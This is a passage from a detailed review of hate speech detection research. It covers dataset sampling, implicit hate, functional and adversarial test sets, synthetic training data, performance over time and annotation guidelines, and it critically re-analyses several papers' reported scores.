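The result was 14.6 for the new dataset and 10.4 for Founta's. A result of 14.6 means that about 13% of the hateful tweets, or roughly 85, contain no listed word. Founta's dataset is much larger and has more such tweets in total, but pooling found more per 1,000 labelled tweets, about 18 compared with 5.

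Pooling still misses any hate that all 25 detectors score as harmless, and those detectors were trained mostly on keyword samples. About two thirds of the tweets in the new test set contain a listed word. Rahman and colleagues labelled no tweets from outside the pool, so the amount of hate there is unknown.

They also report that detectors do much worse on hate without listed words. They retrained three existing detector designs on 80% of the new tweets and tested them on the rest. BERT's F1 for the hateful class was 0.48 on tweets with a listed word and 0.27 on tweets without one. For the other two designs, F1 fell from about 0.35 to 0.14 and 0.09.

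The drop in F1 is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because hate was rarer among tweets without a listed word (5%, compared with 19%), which lowers F1 by itself. If BERT had made errors at the same rates as on tweets with listed words, its F1 would have been about 0.22, lower than its actual score. Recall is a better guide, and it fell from 55% to 27%. But the test set had only 15 hateful tweets without a listed word, of which BERT found four, so finding one more would have raised recall by 7 points.

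The labels are also uncertain, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.16 and 72% raw agreement. The paper's two examples of hate without listed words mock Republicans and liberals. Many guidelines do not treat political groups as protected, so some of the extra coverage may come from a broader definition of hate.

Pooling needs existing datasets, which many languages lack. As an alternative, the team tried active learning, in which a classifier repeatedly picks a post for a person to label and retrains on the result. The classifier started with ten labelled tweets and always picked the unlabelled tweet it rated most likely to be hateful. After half of the tweets had been labelled, it had found about 80% of the hateful ones. But the trial used only tweets from the pooled dataset, where hate is far more common than on Twitter as a whole.

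### Hate without slurs

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) used word lists to exclude slurs. They built the Implicit Hate Corpus from 4.7 million tweets that prominent US hate groups posted between 2015 and 2017, using the three most-followed accounts for each of eight ideologies. They kept tweets with words typical of each ideology, then discarded any that Davidson's detector classed as offensive or that contained a term from Hatebase or a list of swearwords. Only about 3% of the hateful posts in the corpus contain a swearword, compared with 70% in Davidson's dataset.

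Crowd workers labelled 4,909 tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful. They could not reliably tell different kinds of implicit hate apart, so three trained research assistants sorted the implicit tweets into six main classes. The assistants' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.61 in an early check and 0.55 in a later one. To enlarge the three smallest classes, the team used a BERT classifier to find more candidates and added posts from two other datasets. The table shows how this changed the class sizes and what share of each class the best detector missed.

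| Class | Tweets before expansion | Tweets after expansion | Missed by the best detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| White grievance | 1,455 | 1,538 | 29.6% |
| Incitement, including praise of hate groups | 1,176 | 1,269 | 36.3% |
| Stereotypes and misinformation | 1,032 | 1,133 | 23.3% |
| Claims of inferiority | 241 | 863 | 12.3% |
| Irony | 134 | 797 | 9.3% |
| Threats and intimidation | 57 | 666 | 5.5% |

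The expansion raised threats from about 1% of the implicit tweets to 10%, so the final proportions do not show what these groups usually post. The detector missed tweets least often in the three classes the team had enlarged. This fits ElSherief and colleagues' warning that tweets chosen by a classifier might be easier to classify.

The best detector, a version of BERT trained on the corpus, had an F1 of 0.70. Perspective and Davidson's detector, which were not trained on the corpus, scored 0.55 and 0.44. Judging from the reported precision, recall and accuracy, about 36% of the test tweets were hateful, so flagging every tweet would have scored 0.53, barely below Perspective and above Davidson's detector.

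The researchers read 100 hateful tweets that the best detector had missed. Fifteen contained coded symbols such as "#WPWW", for "white pride world wide". Another 25 conveyed hate through how they presented a group, as in a headline about "three Muslims convicted". Adding information about people and groups from two public knowledge bases did not help the detector. Some tweets seem hateful only to readers who know the source, such as a complaint that Disney "will be forced into hiring Americans". The corpus represents a few well-known accounts, and other people may express implicit hate differently.

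*When to Invoke* (2026) still tests on the corpus, along with Davidson's dataset and Toxigen, which has roughly 274,000 statements covering 13 minority groups. Iftikhar and Ayyasamy reviewed 56 detection studies published between 2017 and 2025, and only 17 (30.4%) fully addressed implicit hate, according to Vergani's summary in *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (2026). Treating implicit hate as one class may hide the fact that some kinds are harder to detect than others. *Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) divides it into shallow, targeted and context-dependent kinds, and argues that simple classifiers can handle the shallow kind.

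### Testing one ability at a time

*HateCheck* consists of 29 small tests, each for one ability, because an overall score on real posts doesn't show which kinds of post a detector gets wrong. The team drew 59 candidate abilities from earlier research and from interviews with 21 people at 16 organisations, most of which monitor or report online hate. They kept only those for which they could write posts that were clearly hateful or clearly not. They left out humour because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

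Eighteen tests contain hateful posts, and 11 contain harmless posts that resemble them. For example, "I hate immigrants" has the counterpart "I love immigrants". The team wrote most posts as templates and made a version of each for seven target groups, so a detector's results can be compared across groups. Five annotators checked every post. If fewer than four agreed with a post's intended label, the team dropped that post and all others from the same template, which left 3,728 posts.

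The table shows the share of posts that three detectors classified correctly in some of the tests.

| Test | BERT trained on Davidson's data | BERT trained on Founta's data | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful: slurs | 60% | 41% | 66% |
| Harmless: reclaimed slurs | 40% | 33% | 28% |
| Hateful: negated praise ("[group] lives do not matter") | 85% | 61% | 96% |
| Harmless: negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 13% | 12% | 4% |
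| Harmless: counter-speech that quotes hate to condemn it | 27% | 33% | 16% |
| Harmless: neutral mention of a group | 21% | 59% | 84% |
| Hateful: spaces inserted between letters | 44% | 38% | 74% |
| All 29 tests | 63% | 60% | 77% |

About 69% of the posts are hateful, so a program that flagged everything would have beaten both versions of BERT. The detectors seem to react to hostile phrases regardless of the words around them. A fourth detector, SiftNinja, classified 96% of the negated hate correctly, but only because it rarely flagged anything, and it found 9% of the hateful posts. Results on harmless posts are therefore informative only alongside results on hateful ones.

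The BERT detector trained on Davidson's data correctly classified 35% of the template posts about women and 69% to 74% of posts built from the same templates about other groups. Davidson's annotators tended to label sexism as offensive instead of hateful, which probably explains the gap.

*Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extends the design to ten languages. It leaves out reclaimed slurs and harmless words that look like slurs, because most of these languages have no direct equivalents.

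### Posts written to fool a detector

HateCheck's posts stay the same as detectors improve. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators try, over four rounds, to write posts that a detector would misclassify. The first detector was RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, trained on 11 public datasets with about 469,000 posts. Annotators saw at once how the detector classified each post, and others checked the labels. After about 10,000 posts, the team retrained the detector with the new data and began another round.

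From the second round on, half of the posts were altered copies of the other half. Annotators changed as little as possible to reverse the label, for example by replacing a protected group with "the local council", so the detector had to learn from the words that differed. In the second round, some annotators reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group, so the team banned such templates. In the last two rounds, the team asked annotators to take inspiration from real hateful websites.

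The final dataset has 41,255 posts, of which 54% are hateful. Annotators fooled the detector with 54.7% of posts in the first round and 27.7% in the last. These rates are not fully comparable. Annotators became more skilled, which made the later rounds harder for the detector, but they also wrote the altered copies without seeing the detector's predictions, which probably made those rounds easier. Scores on a fixed set of posts are more reliable. On test posts from the fourth round, macro-averaged F1 was 0.61 for the first detector and 0.76 for the last, which was not trained on posts from that round.

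Subtle hate remained hard to detect. Over the last three rounds, the detector missed 46% of posts expressing implicit hostility, compared with 18% of threats. It had a higher miss rate only for posts supporting hateful people, organisations or events, at 55%.

Accuracy on HateCheck rose from 60% for the first detector to 95% for the last, but the test was not fully independent. In the second round, the team gave annotators a list of known weaknesses to exploit, and HateCheck covers similar ones. Vidgen and colleagues also found 21 posts that matched HateCheck cases apart from capital letters and punctuation.

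The method also introduces a new kind of author bias. A detector performed substantially worse on posts by annotators whose work it had not seen in training, so the team took about half of each test set from such annotators. A detector trained only on first-round posts scored 0.92 on that round's test set but 0.48 on the third round's. Hiring more writers would help, but the project already needed 20 trained people working flexibly over four months, at £16 an hour.

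### How common the hard cases are

Posts chosen or written to be difficult can reveal a model's blind spot, but not how much it matters in practice. On HateCheck, BERT trained on Davidson's data wrongly flagged 73% of the counter-speech that quotes hate. At that rate, it would wrongly flag about 730 such posts in a million if 1,000 were of this kind, but only about seven if ten were. For comparison, a million tweets would contain about 2,900 hateful ones at the prevalence that Tonneau and colleagues estimated. Counter-speech could therefore be a major or negligible source of false positives, and HateCheck's results don't show which because its team decided how many posts each test would have.

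Similarly, 54.7% of posts fooled the first detector in the four-round study, but that figure does not estimate its error rate on a platform. A detector can also improve on deliberately written hard cases and still do badly on ordinary posts, as Tonneau and colleagues later found using a full day of Twitter posts. *HateCheck* warns that a good result shows only the absence of a particular weakness, and recommends using its tests alongside real posts.

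### Posts written by language models

Language models can write far more posts than a team of annotators, and researchers can control what those posts contain. *Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (Calabrese, Sherborne and colleagues, 2025) uses this control to separate insults from their usual targets. If "are terrorists" nearly always refers to Muslims in the training data, a detector may fail to recognise the same insult against another group.

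U-PLEAD is a training set of about 364,000 posts built from PLEAD, a dataset in which annotators had marked the words that name a target, make a threat or express another part of the message. The marked phrases were combined so that each insult appeared equally often with every target, whether protected or not, and language models turned the combinations into posts. A separate set, TARGET, tests detectors on targets or expressions that U-PLEAD does not contain.

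Replacing three quarters of the real training posts with synthetic ones raised micro-averaged F1 on TARGET by 2.5 to 3.4 points, and the highest resulting score was 0.50. A specialist checked 100 posts from each of the eight tests in TARGET and found that 76% had the right label, so the score could not have come close to 1.

The effect on real posts depended on the type of detector. Ordinary classifiers lost about 12% of their performance on PLEAD's own test set. Detectors that marked the parts of a post before deriving its label lost less than 2%, but they lost nearly 30% when trained only on synthetic posts. Calabrese and colleagues suggest that detectors trained this way do not learn how real posts are usually put together.

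*PersonaHate* aims for variety in both speakers and targets. The team used GPT-4o to infer descriptions of the likely writers of hateful posts on 4chan, a largely anonymous forum, and added general descriptions from an existing collection. They selected 2,285 descriptions that differed as much as possible. Eight language models then took on these personas to write positive and negative statements about 34 groups, producing 791,283 usable posts.

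Six AI systems classified each post, and the team labelled it hateful if at least four of them did. In a check of 400 posts, the majority label from three human annotators matched this label 87% of the time. The method has a similar limit to pooling, because it labels hate as harmless when most of the systems miss it. The final training set has 67,452 posts, half of them hateful, with up to 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts per group. In HateXplain, by contrast, the three most common target groups account for 44% of the labelled posts and the ten least common for under 3%.

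The team tested detectors on the machine-written HateBenchSet and on three human-written datasets (HateXplain, Davidson's dataset and Measuring Hate Speech). The table shows F1 before and after training on PersonaHate, with scores for the three human-written datasets averaged.

| Detector | Human-written, before | Human-written, after | HateBenchSet, before | HateBenchSet, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
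| Detoxify-BERT | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Detoxify-RoBERTa | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| RoBERTa from the four-round study | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Cardiff-RoBERTa | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.86 |

For the four detectors already trained on hate speech or toxicity, most of the improvement is on machine-written posts. Cardiff-RoBERTa, which had been trained on 13 existing datasets, became slightly worse on human-written posts. Llama-3.1-8B, a general language model, gained 8 points on human-written posts, but it had no earlier training specific to the task, so human-labelled posts might have helped it as much. HateXplain is a less independent test than the others because the team also used it to decide how many judges had to agree.

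Synthetic posts may also misrepresent how people behave. *Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (2026) compared real cyberbullying conversations with ones written by several language models, and found that they differed systematically in how strong the behaviour was, who did what, and how the exchanges developed. The study did not examine hate speech, but its results support PersonaHate's approach of training on synthetic posts and testing on human-written ones.

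## Models and datasets as language changes, 2020–2026

A dataset reflects how people wrote in the weeks or years its posts cover. Since 2020, several teams have tried to measure how much worse detectors perform on posts newer than their training data, but some of the declines they report have little to do with changes in language.

### Words, meanings, topics and norms

People coin new words, including slurs, deliberately misspell old slurs, and give existing words new meanings. News events bring new topics, targets and accusations. Norms also change, so readers come to see a remark as hateful that they once let pass, or the reverse.

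The word "gammon", which used to mean ham and has become a political insult, shows how these changes overlap. Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hatevolution* that its meaning, usual topic and tone all changed together. Older posts would use the word mainly to talk about food, so a detector trained on them might not flag "that gammon on the news". A list of newly coined words would not help, because the word is old. Training on more recent posts would teach a detector the new meaning, but would not settle whether calling someone a gammon is hateful. Annotators who understand the insult could still disagree about that, and if the norm changes, old labels need revising as well.

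Words can gain or lose an offensive meaning quickly. McGillivray, Alahapperuma and colleagues, in *Leveraging time-dependent lexical features for offensive language detection*, looked for words that had done so between 2019 and 2020. A word often keeps its harmless meaning alongside the new one, as "snowflake" has. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, selected 19 terms with both harmless and derogatory senses from 21,263 entries in nine word lists. Each term also had to appear in American newspapers from 1770 to 1964 and in online posts from 2001 to 2024. They note that most hate speech datasets cover only one to four years, which is too short to show how people used a word before it became an insult.

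In *Evolving Hate Speech Online*, Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini (2025) tried to keep a word list up to date automatically. They began with 749 known toxic words and searched tweets for other words used in similar contexts. They checked the candidates by hand and rejected 36% as harmless or irrelevant, so the method still needs human review. They also report that the accuracy of Davidson's detector fell from 90% to 76% on newer posts. This is weak evidence that the detector became outdated, because the newer posts also came from a different dataset, and cross-dataset tests show losses of this size even without a long gap in time.

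### Testing on later posts

*Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) notes that few researchers had studied how time affects these detectors. One exception was an Italian study by Florio and colleagues (2020). They trained detectors on 11,009 tweets about immigrants, Muslims and Roma from 2015 to 2017, then tested them on about 2,000 tweets from each month between September 2018 and February 2019. Over those six months, F1 for the hateful class fell from 0.56 to 0.33 for AlBERTo, a version of BERT trained on Italian tweets, and from 0.54 to 0.26 for a simpler classifier. Franzese and colleagues still cite the study as evidence that detectors deteriorate sharply.

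However, the share of hateful tweets in the test sets also fell, from 32.5% to 8.6%, which lowers F1 even if a detector works as well as before. In September AlBERTo caught 53.5% of the hateful tweets and, judging from its precision, wrongly flagged about 17% of the harmless ones. With the same error rates in February, its F1 would have been 0.32, close to the actual 0.33. The same calculation for the simpler classifier gives 0.25, against an actual 0.26. The falling share of hateful tweets therefore accounts for the whole decline. The detectors could still have become less accurate between 2017 and September 2018, when the tests began. The falling share may also reflect the labelling, since Florio and colleagues suspected that annotators judged the later tweets less consistently, as their guideline examples came from earlier years.

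Their retraining experiments are better evidence because they compare detectors on the same month. AlBERTo scored 0.43 on the February tweets when trained on about 10,000 tweets from the previous five months, and 0.33 when trained on the 11,009 older ones. Adding the older tweets to the recent ones gave 0.41, so more data did not help. But the recent training tweets also resembled the test tweets in ways unrelated to their date. Both came from the same monitoring project and were complete, while the older collection cut long messages off at 140 characters.

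Jin and colleagues avoided the problem of changing class shares by sorting the abusive and harmless posts separately by date in five datasets across four languages. They trained models on the earliest 70% of each class, tested them on the latest 15%, and compared the results with those from an ordinary random split. The table gives the macro-averaged F1 of RoBERTa for the English datasets and of versions of BERT for the others.

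| Dataset | Period covered | Random split | Later posts | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 0.83 | 0.66 | 16.9 |
| Hate against immigrants, Muslims and Roma, Italian | 26 months | 0.75 | 0.65 | 9.7 |
| Hate speech, Spanish | 10 months | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.8 |
| Sexism on the platform Weibo, Chinese | 8 years | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.7 |
| Founta and colleagues, English | 10 days | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.5 |

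Detection performance barely fell on the dataset covering by far the longest period, so time alone cannot explain the losses on the others. The difference probably comes from the search terms. The Chinese team searched for general words such as "feminism" and "gender discrimination", and the later sexist posts in their dataset use much the same vocabulary as the earlier ones. Waseem and Hovy's search terms included the cooking show *My Kitchen Rules*. Most of the abusive tweets in the test period, which began in March 2015, are about that year's contestants, whose names hardly appear in the earlier tweets used for training.

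The errors fit this explanation. For a version of RoBERTa already trained on 11 public datasets, recall on the abusive tweets fell from 84% to 40%, while precision rose from 83% to 88%. The detector missed a tweet calling a contestant "such a horrible person", for example, but recognised abuse of the same people when it contained a word like "blondes". It is debatable whether the missed tweets are sexist. The outside reviewer of this dataset had already disagreed with Waseem and Hovy about a similar complaint.

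OpenAssistant, a language model that classified tweets from an instruction alone, scored 0.71 on the later tweets and 0.64 on the randomly chosen ones, perhaps because more of the later tweets contained swearwords. The loss therefore comes from the mismatch between training and test tweets, not from the later tweets being harder. That mismatch could include authors as well as topics, since two people wrote over 70% of the sexist tweets and a split by date may have separated one person's tweets from the other's. Jin and colleagues did not control for this.

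Removing topic words from the data to make the detector less dependent on topics narrowed the gap between its scores on the random and later test sets from 12.9 to 9.7 points. This was mainly because the score on the random test set fell from 0.88 to 0.82. The score on later tweets also fell, from 0.75 to 0.72, so the smaller gap would not help a platform that needs to classify new posts.

The Italian result is less certain than the English one because its test set was small. The reported scores imply that it had about 80 hateful tweets, so the fall in recall from 50% to 31% means the model missed about 15 more of them.

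### Twenty models on six years of Reddit comments

*Hatevolution* extended this research to 20 models, including GPT-4o, several open language models, the Perspective scorer, and four versions of RoBERTa from the project in which annotators wrote posts to fool a detector. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested the models on Reddit comments from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. They asked the language models to label each comment "respectful" or "toxic" without giving them labelled examples. For most models, F1 fell over time on hateful comments and rose on harmless ones. GPT-4o had the best average, but its F1 on hateful comments fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022. The researchers suggest that models rely on older word associations and miss newer ones.

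As in the Italian study, the mix of comments could produce the same pattern. The paper does not give the share of hateful comments in each year, but the scores of one weak model, FLAN-T5-small, reveal it. Its F1 on hateful comments was zero in every year, so it flagged none of them correctly. Suppose it labelled everything harmless. Its recall for the harmless class would then be 1 and its precision would equal q, the share of comments that are harmless:

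F1 (harmless) = 2q / (1 + q), so q = F1 / (2 − F1)

In 2017 its harmless F1 was 0.671, which gives a harmless share of q = 0.671 / 1.329, or about 50%. In 2022 the F1 was 0.828, so q was about 71%. The hateful share therefore fell from about 50% to 29%. The next table repeats this calculation for each year and shows what a detector would score if it caught 80% of hateful comments and wrongly flagged 30% of harmless ones every year.

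| Year | Estimated share hateful | F1 with fixed error rates | Actual F1 of GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.63 | 0.60 |

A detector whose error rates never changed would have lost 0.13 of the 0.16 that GPT-4o lost in F1. GPT-4o's error rates can be calculated from its two F1 scores for each year and the class shares. Its recall was about 80% in both 2017 and 2022, but its false positive rate rose from about 30% to 36%, which explains the remaining 0.03. That rise may be chance, because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 comments. About 60 of those would be harmless, so a rise of six percentage points is fewer than four comments.

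The change in the shares of hateful and harmless comments also explains the paper's example of decline. The open model mT0-large's score fell from 0.50 to 0.38 on hateful comments and rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on harmless ones. With its 2017 error rates and the 2022 class shares, it would have scored 0.38 and 0.64.

The comments were also no newer than GPT-4o's training data, which extend to October 2023, so even a real decline over these years would not show how a model handles language that appeared after its training.

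The comments are also an odd test of English hate speech. They come from *Improving the Detection of Multilingual Online Attacks with Rich Social Media Data* (Haber, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023), which built its dataset from Reddit forums connected with Singapore and its region. The researchers filtered out English, and 81% of the 15,000 labelled comments are in Indonesian. Their test set, which they also translated with Google Translate, is the same size as the set of 3,000 comments in *Hatevolution*, so the "English version" appears to be machine-translated Indonesian. Machine translation may replace a new slang word with a standard one or mistranslate it, which would obscure the vocabulary changes that the experiment was meant to capture.

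Haber and colleagues labelled "online attacks", which include insults to individuals, institutions and the media. Of the 945 attacks in their test set, 679 were on individuals and only 81 on social groups. Most of the "hateful" comments in the yearly test would therefore not count as hate speech under the usual definitions. Annotators also often disagreed about what was an attack (Fleiss' kappa 0.31). The team picked some of the 3,000 comments at random and others by keyword or with the help of a classifier, so the falling share of attacks does not show that these forums became less hostile.

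### New words and old benchmarks

A second experiment in *Hatevolution* isolates new words more directly. It uses 341 pairs of sentences from Reddit that differ only in that a word or phrase that emerged between 2020 and 2023 replaces an older equivalent. The new terms include "doomscrolling", "long covid", and "ice" for vehicles that run on petrol or diesel. Three of the researchers labelled the sentences as hateful or not, with an average kappa of 0.67. Because both sentences in a pair have the same meaning, a model should give them the same label.

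Six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. GPT-4o did so for 9.4%, Perspective for 2.9% and FLAN-T5-small for none. A low rate is not always a good sign, since a model that labels every sentence harmless never changes its label. Average rates were similar, between 5.3% and 6.5%, whether the new term was a coinage, a blend of existing words or an old word with a new meaning.

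These rates show that models are sensitive to wording, but not that novelty is the cause. The experiment never replaces one familiar word with another, and some models might change their labels nearly as often if it did. It also provides little evidence about new slurs, because few of the sentences appear to be hateful. OpenAI's Moderation API also never changed its label. If it labeled every sentence harmless, its macro-averaged F1 of 0.48 implies that only about 6% of the sentences, or roughly 20 of the 341, are hateful. Most label changes would then have to involve harmless sentences.

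Di Bonaventura and colleagues asked whether a model's rank on established tests predicts its rank in these two experiments. The established tests were HateCheck, HateXplain, the Implicit Hate Corpus, and the posts that annotators had written to fool a detector. They report rank correlations between −0.15 and −0.28 for the yearly test and between −0.31 and 0.19 for the new words. They conclude that the established tests do not reliably predict performance on changing language.

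The printed figures do not support such a strong conclusion. With only 20 models, all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. For example, the interval for HateCheck and the yearly test runs from −0.59 to 0.13, which is compatible with a fairly strong negative relation, no relation, or a weak positive one.

The correlations also don't match the scores in the paper's tables. Recalculating them from the 20 models' ranks on those scores gives 0.66 to 0.75 for the yearly test and 0.57 to 0.68 for macro-averaged F1 on the new-word sentences. By the paper's method, the 90% interval for a correlation of 0.66 would run from about 0.37 to 0.83, well above zero. GPT-4o ranks first on the yearly test and fifth on HateCheck, while FLAN-T5-small is second to last on one and last on the other. Models that did well on the old tests therefore mostly did well on the new ones, although this may just reflect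 the gap between strong and very weak models.

### Datasets that shrink

Language changes after a dataset is collected, and the dataset can also lose posts. Jin's team had the text for three of their five datasets. For the Founta dataset and the Italian one, they had neither the text nor the dates of the tweets, so they used tweet IDs to download them through a Twitter service for academics.

| Dataset | Original size | Posts Jin's team could use | Share remaining |
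|---|---|---|---|
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 | 37,881 | 47% |
| Italian | 6,928 | 3,962 | 57% |
| Chinese | 8,969 | 8,769 | 98% |
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 | 16,906 | Over 99.9% |
| Spanish | 6,000 | 6,000 | 100% |

Deletions account for only part of the losses in the first two rows, because Jin and colleagues also removed duplicates from every dataset and left out Founta's spam class. Still, the contrast with the other rows shows how much publishing the text matters.

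Losses also do not always grow with time. In 2020, Madukwe and colleagues could retrieve only half as many of Founta's tweets as Jin's team used in a paper published in 2023. The two teams may have accessed the tweets differently, or some accounts may have become visible again.

Missing posts can distort a test of change over time. Older posts have had longer to disappear. If openly abusive posts disappear first, the early part of a dataset will look milder than it originally was, and a detector trained on it might miss open abuse in later posts. In a split by date, those misses would look like the result of a change in language.

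Teams can avoid some of these losses by keeping the text, but they also need new posts to track later changes in language. Haber and colleagues got their comments from Pushshift, a public archive of Reddit, and Ali and colleagues drew theirs from Twitter's public 1% stream between January 2021 and December 2022. Di Bonaventura and colleagues warn that collecting posts continuously from social media is now difficult, which makes their yearly test hard to extend beyond 2022. The new-word test is easier to keep current because researchers can take new terms from sources such as Wiktionary and Urban Dictionary.

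## How guidelines change what counts as hateful, 2020–2026

Two teams can label the same post differently because they define hate speech differently. In *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?*, Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner (2020) compared the definitions behind six English datasets and concluded that most public datasets are incompatible because researchers define equivalent concepts in many different ways.

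### One post under three definitions

Suppose someone writes, "Norlanders get all the new council flats while the rest of us wait." Norlanders are an immigrant minority from the fictional country in the earlier example. The table applies three of the definitions that Fortuna and colleagues quote to this sentence.

| Dataset | Relevant part of the definition | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | Criticising a minority "without a well founded argument" | Racist |
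| Davidson | Expressing hatred towards a group, or intending to demean, humiliate or insult its members | Neither hateful nor offensive |
| HatEval | Presenting an ethnic group as a competitor for government resources | Hateful |

Davidson's label is the least certain, because an annotator who suspected a deliberate insult could choose "hate speech". If the post complained about disabled people instead, it would still meet Waseem and Hovy's criterion, but their annotators could only label it racist, sexist or neither.

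Even within one dataset, the classes may be inconsistent. In a set of Wikipedia comments from a public competition, "obscene", "insult" and "threat" are supposed to be kinds of toxicity. Fortuna and colleagues found that 317 comments labelled "obscene", 301 labelled "insult" and 22 labelled "threat" lacked the label "toxic".

*DefVerify* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2024) checks six datasets' published definitions of hate speech for nine features. The table shows six of these features, with a dash where the definition does not mention one. Dominant groups are groups such as men or white people.

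| Dataset | Names target groups | Attacks on dominant groups | Incitement to violence | Insults to a group | Stereotypes | Slurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written to fool a detector (Vidgen and colleagues) | Yes | Excluded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Waseem and Hovy | Yes | Excluded | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Yes | Included | Yes | – | – | – |
| Davidson | – | – | Yes | Yes | – | – |
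| Founta | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – |
| HateXplain | Yes | Included | – | – | – | – |

Across all nine features, 24 of the 54 entries are blank. Of the six definitions, two exclude "White men are trash", two could include it, and annotators decide for themselves under the other two. Definitions also differ on political hostility. The worked examples in *xList-Hate* treat political affiliation as unprotected, so a call to kill everyone who voted for a policy does not count as an attack on a protected group. But "Greens are vermin" is hateful under one of the two definitions that Tonneau's team applied to the same day of tweets.

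A clear definition does not guarantee that a detector will follow it. Khurana and colleagues trained two language models on each dataset and tested them on an extended version of HateCheck, expecting at least 80% accuracy on any feature that the dataset's definition covers. Models trained on Davidson's tweets recognised incitement to violence well but did only moderately on insults to groups, which the definition also includes. Models trained on Measuring Hate Speech missed much of the hate against groups named in its definition. The tests cannot show whether these shortfalls came from the choice of posts, the annotators' reading of the definition or the training.

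### Whether the writer's intent matters

Davidson's definition depends partly on what the writer meant, which annotators usually have to guess from a single post. Wang and colleagues surveyed 135 datasets and found that 36% of definitions refer to an aim, such as inciting violence or insulting someone, and 60% specify the basis of the hate, such as religion or ethnicity.

A user's other posts might reveal the intent behind a tweet. Xiao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Tackling Label Errors in Individual-Level Natural Language Understanding*, tried this with 76 HateXplain tweets that the original annotators had disagreed on. Three of the researchers read other tweets by each user, applied the United Nations definition of hate speech, and discussed any disagreements. They changed 37 of the 76 labels and described the ones they replaced as errors.

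That conclusion is too strong. When two annotators outvote a third, a third of the votes already go against the final label, so relabeling would change many labels even under the original instructions. The researchers also changed the definition and the context together, so it is impossible to tell how much the extra tweets helped. Even with those tweets, their own agreement before discussion was only 0.52 (Krippendorff's alpha).

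### One standard or many opinions

Teams can write prescriptive guidelines, which use detailed rules to try to reduce disagreement between annotators, or descriptive ones, which let them record that disagreement as information about what people think. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that teams should choose between the two before labelling begins, based on how they will use the data.

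The case for prescriptive guidelines is strongest when someone has to enforce a rule. A platform needs to treat similar posts alike, whoever reviews them, and a detector can learn to do so only from labels that follow the platform's policy. Written rules also let outsiders see and challenge the standard. But somebody has to choose that standard, and no set of rules covers every post, not even Facebook's moderation guidelines, which ran to 300 pages when they leaked in 2021.

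Descriptive guidelines suit research into what people find hateful, a question with no single right answer. Annotators' answers can show which posts divide readers and which groups object to them. A platform could also use the answers to estimate how many users would accept the removal of a post. This requires a well-chosen sample of people, as in an opinion survey, probably with dozens or hundreds rating each post. Sap's team had 641 people rate the same posts, but could cover only 15 posts.

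To illustrate the difference, Röttger's team randomly divided 60 crowd workers in the UK into three groups of 20. All labelled the same 200 tweets from Davidson's dataset, on which the original annotators had split two to one. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second used detailed guidelines to decide whether each tweet met the criteria for hate speech. The third made the same decision with only a one-sentence definition.

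| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| One-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given a short definition agreed no more than those asked for their opinions, which fits the German experiment by Ross and colleagues. Kappa was higher with detailed guidelines. Class balance does not explain this difference, because the agreement expected by chance, calculated from the kappa formula, was between 67% and 72% in all three groups.

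If kappa approximates the reliability of one annotator, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the average opinion of 14 people a reliability of (14 × 0.20) / (1 + 13 × 0.20), or 0.78. By this estimate, one person with the detailed guidelines was about as consistent as the average of 14 people giving their own views.

Annotators can label consistently even if the guidelines define hate speech poorly. The result may also depend on the tweets. All the tweets in the Davidson dataset contain a word from the same lexicon, so a few rules about slurs could have determined many of the labels. Detailed guidelines might help less with more varied posts.

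If 20 annotators split evenly over a post under prescriptive guidelines, either some of them misapplied the rules or the rules do not cover the post, and the team can retrain the annotators or rewrite the guidelines. Under descriptive guidelines, an even split may accurately reflect that people are divided. It could also come from careless reading, and agreement coefficients cannot distinguish the two. A low kappa therefore suggests a quality problem in a prescriptive dataset, but mainly reflects how subjective the task is in a descriptive one.

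### What teams do in practice

Röttger and colleagues judged how descriptive or prescriptive 11 papers on hate speech and other abuse were. The studies by Sap's and Kumar's teams were clearly descriptive. The dataset of posts written to fool a detector was clearly prescriptive, with detailed guidelines and an expert to settle disputes. Founta's dataset was moderately prescriptive. Waseem and Hovy's dataset and Davidson's, two of the most reused, fitted neither approach.

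Even a long list of explicit criteria can leave much to personal judgement. Fortuna's team recommend such lists and give Waseem and Hovy's as a model, but one of its 11 criteria is support for a "problematic" hashtag, and annotators must decide for themselves what is problematic.

More than half of the datasets surveyed by Wang and colleagues include no information about their annotators. This omission matters most for descriptive datasets because they are meant to record people's opinions. Age and gender are each available for 33 datasets, and political leaning for only three.

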